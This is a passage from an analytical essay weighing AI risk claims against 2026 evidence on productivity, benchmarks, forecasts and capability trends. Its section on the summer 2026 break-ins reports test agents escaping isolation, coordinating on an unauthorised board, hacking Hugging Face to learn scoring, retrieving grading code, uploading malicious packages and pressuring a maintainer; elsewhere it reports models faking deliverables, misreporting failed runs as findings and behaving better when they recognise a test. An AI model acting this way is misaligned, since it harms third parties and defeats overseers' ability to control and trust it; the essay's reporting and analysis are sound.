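That is probably right, though the programmers' reluctance shows only how much they like AI, and the first trial showed that people can like it even when it slows them down. Critics can't fairly cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI, but nobody has measured current AI's effect as carefully.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but they gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, for how much it had raised the value of their work. Speed can rise much more than value, for example when someone uses AI to build a dashboard that nobody needs.

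METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

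*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. The data are records of finished work, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Some of the time that programmers saved therefore became extra work for their colleagues.

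### Whole jobs

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can produce the finished work a client would expect from a freelancer. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architectural plans, product designs, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human experts compare the AI's files with the professional's, and the AI succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

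When Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety released the index in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. The best agents still failed on almost four in five projects.

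Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Later ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours of working time and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had the same kind of help, so better models explain much of the improvement.

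The index also shows that METR's time horizons translate badly to other kinds of work, so a 27-hour horizon on software tasks can't be used to predict how well a model would do a freelance musician's job. On the index's projects, models were no less likely to succeed when the work took humans longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

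Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A supervisor would still have rejected or revised every result. Hong tested the newest models in November 2026 and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they also fell short of the employee standard.

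Epoch had, however, removed the task of making basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it is a sensible way to find out what AI still can't do, but it leaves a success out of the average. If a test drops every task AI masters, its results will show AI failing for as long as any tasks remain.

The AI newsletter Latent Space described the same GPT-6 Astra very differently, calling it a fully capable AI engineer after a month in which it trained other models, labelled data and directed 20 to 50 agents at once. The newsletter estimated that about $100 bought two days of work for which a junior engineer would charge $200 to $1,000 a day. OpenAI had given it early access, and it covered Astra first because OpenAI's trial limits were the most generous.

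Their account may still be accurate. They chose their own projects, could steer the model towards whatever it did well and were happy with an "incomplete but functional" replacement for two commercial services. Epoch, by contrast, chose its tasks in advance and marked them against a fixed list. Towards AI's *TAI #209* describes an experience similar to the first account. After a few days with Fable 5, Towards AI had begun trying it first on almost every task, but found that people still had to choose the goal, supply the background and review the results.

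### Errors of fact and errors of judgement

The best-known flaw of language models is that they make things up. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The European Broadcasting Union reported in October 2025 that journalists had checked some 3,000 answers about the news from four popular AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. One in five had a major inaccuracy.

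Those assistants ran on models that are now more than a year old. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the remaining gaps in the best models are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors and invented facts. Mollick uses these models constantly and had early access to Fable 5.2. But he offers an impression rather than an error rate, and it covers one of the most expensive models available, while many people use cheaper ones.

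The errors that Epoch AI found fit his description. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. This mistake is harder to catch than an invented court case, which takes a few minutes to look up, because spotting it takes someone who could have designed the experiment.

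The Remote Labor Index describes a case closer to faking. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have seen the model's flaws.

Using AI to check AI does not yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched the human experts'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the experts had passed 6.25%. It often could not operate the professional software well enough to see what was wrong.

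### Why profits have barely moved

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees use AI at work daily and 53% use it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that has stopped growing.

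Profit is an imperfect measure, because when every competitor cuts the same cost, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Even so, the figures are modest for a technology that its makers compare to the industrial revolution. Critics are right to cite them whenever an executive talks as if the transformation had already happened.

These results don't imply that the models are weak, because a model can do some long jobs well and still save little or no time. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, an AI does it well enough one time in five, and checking the AI's work takes an hour. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average job takes one hour of checking and eight of redoing, or nine hours in total. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average rises to ten and a half, which is longer than doing the job without AI.

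In the first case, an AI that succeeded less than 10% of the time wouldn't be worth using, so its success rate could rise from 1% to 9% without affecting the employer's profits. If it succeeded 80% of the time, the average job would take only three hours. Weak effects today are therefore compatible with rapid improvement, though they don't show that it will continue.

Lack of background knowledge is another obstacle. In an essay, Epoch AI goes through some real messages to find out why models that write fluent emails haven't taken over anyone's inbox. To answer a message about a job, the AI would have to know the recipient's schedule and whether he wants the job. To follow up a conversation about a project, it would have to know what the two people had said. A new employee picks up such things within months, but AI models are poor at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)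 reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy, and that the best models are already not worth their price for many tasks. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect those models to matter most. An average over the whole economy would hide a large effect in a few such fields.

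An AI's low average success rate is reassuring about some dangers but almost irrelevant to others. A company that automates its accounts needs an AI that is right nearly every time. Hacking is more like burglary. A burglar who tries the doors along a street needs only one to be unlocked, and he loses little by trying the rest. An AI that fails at most freelance projects can therefore still be dangerous to a bank.

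### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and restricted its release, saying that its ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous for the general public. Many critics saw an advertisement. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who pointed out that the industry had used "too dangerous to release" before. (OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.)

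In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport illustrates his charge of "doom trolling" by imagining Ford warning in a handsome report that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison works well against a company that warns and keeps selling, but less well against the decision about Mythos. A real carmaker would stop selling such trucks to the public, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

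The details deserved more suspicion. Quanta Magazine (2026) revisits the safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. In it, OpenAI described how the model got a person, hired online, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. OpenAI's account left out the prompts and interventions with which people had helped the model, and so exaggerated GPT-4's independence.

For a model that finds software flaws, the most serious omission would be the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be harmless or nonexistent. A model that flags almost everything will also flag the real flaws. A large number of reported flaws is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability until somebody has checked them, and restricting access to the model limited how many people could do so.

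Some outside evidence came later. Epoch AI found that public disclosures of software flaws jumped after Mythos appeared, and took this as a sign that AI was finding them on a large scale. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos was responsible, because other models were improving too. In November the Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence blamed that kind of patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Because patching is risky and tedious, the rush suggests that most of these organisations believed the flaws were real.

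Anthropic's rivals also reached similar abilities within months. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws could help defenders, but that stronger safeguards were needed. This is weaker evidence than Epoch's count because OpenAI, like Anthropic, was describing its own product. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, keeping a model like Mythos from the public gives defenders about half a year to prepare.

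The hacking ability was therefore real, and the announcement may also have been good publicity. It is harder to say how far ahead Mythos was in April, because none of this later evidence includes the false-positive rate.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would be scored, rather than at stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private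 grading code.

Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

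OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", but Newport calls it negligence. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that the company took a common technology that millions of programmers use safely, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one of them will finish the course. LeCun's complaint about badly designed test environments is similar, and Paris Marx's distrust of dramatic press coverage is consistent with Newport's view. California made a similar charge in a lawsuit in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

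Newport thinks the incidents were harmful and expects more of them if the companies carry on as they are. He predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and disagrees with people who treat a break-in as a step towards extinction.

Negligence explains how the agents reached the internet, but not what they did there. A calculator carelessly left connected to the internet would do nothing. The agents' behaviour is easier to dismiss if they were only following instructions or honestly believed that their targets were fake, and both explanations can be tested.

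The innocent explanation may hold for Anthropic's four cases, because the company had told the models that nothing was real. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was investigating itself, but a company protecting its reputation would more naturally have blamed only the configuration mistake.

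A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute provides better evidence. During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario, this time telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, even though, when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

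So confusion about what was real can't fully explain the behaviour, at least for that model. The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not have used the model in this state. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which suggests training can reduce the behaviour. But they also said more often that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere.

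The number of companies involved is consistent with both readings. If four firms' models all broke into real systems, one reckless team at OpenAI can't be the cause. But the four firms run similar tests and are under the same pressure to score well on them, so they could all have been negligent in the same way.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the larger fear that AI agents will try to seize lasting control or harm people. Breaking rules to find out how a test is scored falls far short of that, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that these agents had such aims. The incidents do support a modest part of Bostrom's theory, because agents pursuing an ordinary goal acquired information and access that nobody meant them to have.

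By October, professional testers of AI agents knew about the summer's break-ins. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still lists three incidents that month in which agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not obtain any private data.

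## How earlier predictions turned out

Critics of the warnings often cite earlier alarms that did not come true. People who issue warnings reply with lists of things AI has done that sceptics said it couldn't. Either side can make its case look strong by choosing favourable examples, so the rule for choosing them has to come first. The predictions below are well-known ones that people or groups in the dispute published before anyone knew the outcome. Each has a deadline or describes something that others could later check. This rule excludes undated warnings of extinction and undated assurances that AI is safe.

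Well-known predictions aren't a random sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a fairer baseline because it makes about ten forecasts each year and grades them all publicly. Of the 69 graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. People who follow AI closely are therefore wrong about a third of the time even one year ahead, so a single bad miss is weak evidence against a forecaster.

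A forecast can be about capability (what AI can do), adoption (how widely people use it) or harm (what damage it causes). Forecasters often get one of these right and another wrong.

### Predictions that AI would do more

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version 8% of the size. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking media attention, a charge that *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right.

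OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and readers in a Cornell survey rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. So OpenAI was right about the capability, but the harm it feared didn't appear in those nine months, when the full model was still private. The November release was a better test because anyone could then download the model, and no well-known disaster followed.

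The warning was therefore exaggerated for GPT-2, though OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible and that it expected the danger to grow as models became more reliable. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the original announcement. Both were at Anthropic seven years later when it restricted Claude Mythos for a similar reason, so critics had some cause to be suspicious.

Critics also often cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. The longer quotation in The New Republic includes "It might be 10 years". Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and still has too few, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were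 obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis. On narrow tasks he was right almost at once. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But radiologists have to recognise far more than pneumonia. On a 2026 test of 200 varied cases, they scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 general-purpose AI models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The gap has narrowed quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that on the first version of that test, in 2025, the best model's accuracy rose from 30% to 57% within months, while specialists scored 83%.

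Hinton's career advice would have been bad even if he had been right about how well AI would read images. Radiologists also consult other doctors and perform procedures, and America's public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Cheaper scans also increased demand. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, so the false predictions did some harm.

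The 2023 pause letter is harder to score because its signers gave no dates or probabilities. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. Companies have since trained much more powerful models, and most people still have jobs.

Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, had made more specific warnings in December 2022. In *Review of past predictions*, he writes that AI-generated misinformation did become widespread, but that its effects were "less than I feared". He had also predicted deaths associated with chatbots, and he counts one case in 2023 and apparently another in 2024. Elon Musk, another signer, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates that forecast "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

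### Predictions that AI would do less

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast progress and disasters in several fields. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to reach their deadlines.

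The superforecasters and the experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three written tests. Across all four results, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

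The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

A more worried group forecast AI progress more accurately, though over only one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw a more than 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected too much on a programming test (88% against 80.9%) and too little on a hacking test (62% against 82%). They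 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecasts show little sign of exaggerating AI's progress to frighten others.

Marcus has one of the longest public records of any sceptic. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He was right that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. But in most of the 17 he predicted that something would continue, such as models making things up or copyright lawsuits over AI. Assuming no change was hard to beat in the tournament as well, so a high score on such questions is only modest evidence of insight. Marcus also judged the predictions himself, and some used vague phrases such as "far from reliable". He does admit he was "flat out wrong" about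 investors, having doubted that OpenAI would raise another huge sum.

He expected to do worse in 2026. AI became an issue in the midterm elections, as he predicted. His claim that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble looks doubtful after Anthropic's record share sale, although he said valuations might rise before they fell.

His predictions about particular tasks are more useful because AI could plainly prove them wrong. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

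- explain what is going on in a film
- reliably answer questions about a novel
- cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI wouldn't manage three of them.

The last of these predictions looks closest to failing. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an OpenAI model itself wrote the Lean proofs for the company's ten results of August 2026. Marcus's prediction hasn't strictly failed yet, because this doesn't show that the model can formalise whatever proof a mathematician gives it.

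In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a new bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage can't win without at least one of those, even if AI can do the other seven. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the things he had proposed before 2030.

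Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet that AI wouldn't write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The bet grew out of a social media thread in March 2025, and by August 2026 he had already conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Recent forecasts can go out of date even faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks that already looked clearly too low by early March.

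### Limits that critics called decisive in 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that evidence from 2023 to 2025 refutes each step of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its most important claim is that no AI had improved itself in a sustained way without people directing it. There is still no public evidence that one has, even though models now do much of the coding at the companies that build them. El Louadi also lists making things up as a limit of the models, and they still do this, although the best ones do it less crudely.

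The evidence for a slowdown has held up badly. El Louadi points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. But gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100%. El Louadi also plots a smooth line of "observed" progress that shows no acceleration. El Louadi calculated the line from growth in computing power, using a formula that converts it into smooth improvement, so the line couldn't have shown AI accelerating its own development. METR's time horizons, which come from tests of actual models, have since started growing faster.

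El Louadi also writes that catastrophic failure rates had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", without citing a measurement. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is hard to reconcile with the claimed trend, although it wasn't a catastrophe.

### Amodei and AI 2027

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025 without AI reaching 90%, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The second passed in March 2026. Even at Anthropic, which makes a popular coding tool and uses it heavily, Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 was "over 90%", according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. Amodei's forecast, which also promoted a product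 his company sells, was roughly right about where Anthropic was heading but wrong about the date and about how fast everyone else would follow.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the group chose the less flattering method because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

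The scenario's specific predictions varied considerably in accuracy. It predicted that AI would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It correctly described AI agents as impressive but unreliable, and said that personal assistants would struggle to attract users. But it put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was two months at most.

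The figures for 2026 are just as mixed. In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annual revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic had passed that revenue by August, but it listed at $1.5 trillion. In a central version of the forecast behind the scenario, AI could complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR's November figure was 27 hours at only 50% reliability, so AI will almost certainly not reach that milestone this month. The scenario also has AI making AI research 1.9 times as fast, but nobody has properly measured whether this has happened.

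At 65% of the predicted speed, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power to slow, which would delay this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Another scenario, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge.

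| Prediction | Date | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will outperform radiologists | 2016 | Diagnosis within five or ten years | Ahead on some narrow tasks, behind on a broad test |
| OpenAI: people could misuse GPT-2 | 2019 | Misuse after release | No strong evidence by November 2019 |
| Marcus: AI won't formalise arbitrary proofs | 2022 | Ability in 2029 | Open; AI has formalised proofs of its own |
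| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI reaching Olympiad gold when it did | 2022 | Result at the Olympiad | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| Marcus: misinformation will spread and do damage | 2022 | Spread and effects | Spread widely; less damage than he feared |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
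| Litt: AI won't write a paper for a prestigious journal | 2025 | Quality of an AI-written paper | Litt conceded by August 2026 |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code, then nearly all | March 2025 | Share after six and twelve months | Missed both deadlines |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Best score by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: $55 billion in revenue for the leading company | April 2025 | Annual rate by 2026 | Anthropic passed it by August |
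| *AI 2027*: three-week tasks at 80% reliability | April 2025 | End of 2026 | Far behind in November |

People who expected more from AI were mostly wrong about dates and about how quickly a new ability would change jobs or cause damage. People who expected less were least accurate about AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer or an examiner can check the answer, and most accurate in predicting that AI would remain unreliable in ordinary use. Revenue is an exception, because even the worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey underestimated it.

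### Why a good record doesn't validate a p(doom)

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 90% chance of superhuman AI by 2040. One thinks it would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks the chance would be 0.1%. Their figures for p(doom) are 45% and 0.09%, yet they could make identical predictions about next year's benchmarks. If those predictions came true, we still wouldn't know which forecaster to believe about extinction, because mathematics scores don't measure what goals a superhuman system would have or whether people could control it.

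The tournament's results fit this reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In a smaller project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

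The record of capability predictions matters to someone whose estimate of the danger depended on how fast AI would improve. The Olympiad result should worry a sceptic who thought extinction unlikely mainly because AI was improving slowly. Someone who expected disaster in 2027 because *AI 2027* seemed convincing should be less afraid of that year, because progress has been slower than the scenario predicted.

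The lack of a catastrophe so far also needs careful interpretation. El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of one soon. This argument counts against anyone who thought existing systems were already likely to destroy us. Suppose someone had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in each of the seven years from 2020 to 2026. She would have given a 48% chance of no catastrophe over the whole period, while someone who saw no danger would have given 100%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the second person's view over hers by about two to one.

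But Yudkowsky and Soares, like most people who fear extinction, expect the danger to come from machines much more capable than today's. Their theory and the sceptics' theory both predicted that humanity would survive until now, so our survival hardly favours either.

Smaller events can help show sooner which theory is right, so the 22 participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The 2022 tournament also has questions due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

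## Weighing present flaws against the pace of progress

Legislators can't wait until 2030 to see which forecasters were right. They have to judge the danger from today's AI models, which prove new theorems but still fail at most freelance projects. Critics of the warnings cite those failures, while people who issue warnings cite how quickly the models are improving. A flaw in today's models is reassuring about the future only if it will last and would keep a model from doing harm, and we can check both conditions at least roughly.

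### How fast a flaw is shrinking

Showing that a flaw is shrinking takes at least two measurements on the same test. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to about 21% in a year. Successes grew more than eightfold, while failures fell by only about a fifth. A client who has to redo the failed projects will hardly notice the improvement, but a forecaster should take it seriously, because if a small success rate keeps multiplying, failures fall slowly at first and then quickly.

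The longest series of measurements is METR's 50% time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues put at up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. The horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach that length, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Approximate date |
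|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest estimate | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's estimate for 2019 to early 2025 | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
| 12 months | An assumed slowdown | 32 months | Mid-2029 |

An error in the starting point matters less than a slowdown in progress. If the true horizon today were half of METR's figure, models would need one extra doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the current pace. If each doubling took 12 months instead of 3.6, the result would be delayed by almost two years.

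Short stretches of the record are a bad guide to the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revisited her January forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours. Soon after she made it, METR's figure jumped from about five hours to 12, and by March she thought her median was much too low. If the horizon had kept growing at the pace of that jump, it would have reached roughly 300 hours by November. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her January median.

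Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months. The comparison isn't fair, because METR added longer and harder tasks in between, but it is a reason to take the seven-month row seriously. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and a share can't keep multiplying once it is large. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold yearly growth the commentary described.

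The table uses the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. With the same illustrative slope as before (β = 0.6), a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours. Reaching an 80% horizon of a working month would then take six doublings, or 21 months at the current pace.

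Naam's comparison with company data lengthens the timetable much more, because it implies that OpenAI's models reach 80% reliability only on 12-minute tasks in the company's own work. Getting from 12 minutes to a month would take almost ten doublings, or about three years at 3.6 months per doubling and more than five and a half years at seven months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. So someone can accept that progress is exponential and still not expect AI to do a month of ordinary research work before the 2030s.

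None of these is a date for the arrival of superhuman AI, because a model could finish month-long programming tasks with checkable answers and still lack the judgement to run a project.

### When unreliability protects people

Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time, and success is obvious, as when a password opens an account. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, so the model succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a second model does a job that requires ten correct steps in a row. It gets each step right 95% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes along the way. It finishes the job correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, even though it is much more accurate on each step than the first model is on each attempt. Unreliability therefore hampers work like accounting, where every step must be right, more than crimes like burglary,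 where one successful attempt is enough.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model fails because it lacks a skill, it will usually fail again for the same reason. GPT-5 never solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so even unlimited attempts would have raised its success rate to only about two thirds.

Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. A hacking agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts would almost certainly get in if it could make a hundred independent attempts. If each failure has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm that shuts the agent down, its chance of getting in falls to about one in three. With monitoring, the agent's unreliability again helps protect the target, provided that someone responds to the alarm.

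Taking lasting control of the world resembles the ten-step job more than the password, since it would presumably require many correct steps, some hidden from people watching. So today's errors are more reassuring about extinction than about cyberattacks, but they won't stay reassuring if models learn to catch their own mistakes. If a model that gets each step right 95% of the time could notice every failure and retry once, its success rate per step would rise to 99.75%, and it would finish the ten-step job 98% of the time.

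### Compute, money and data

Training better models has required ever more computing power, or compute. A company that spends $5 billion a year on compute and triples its spending every year will spend $135 billion a year after three years and $1.2 trillion after five. Cheaper chips help, but spending can't grow that fast for long, so *AI 2027* expects growth in compute to slow.

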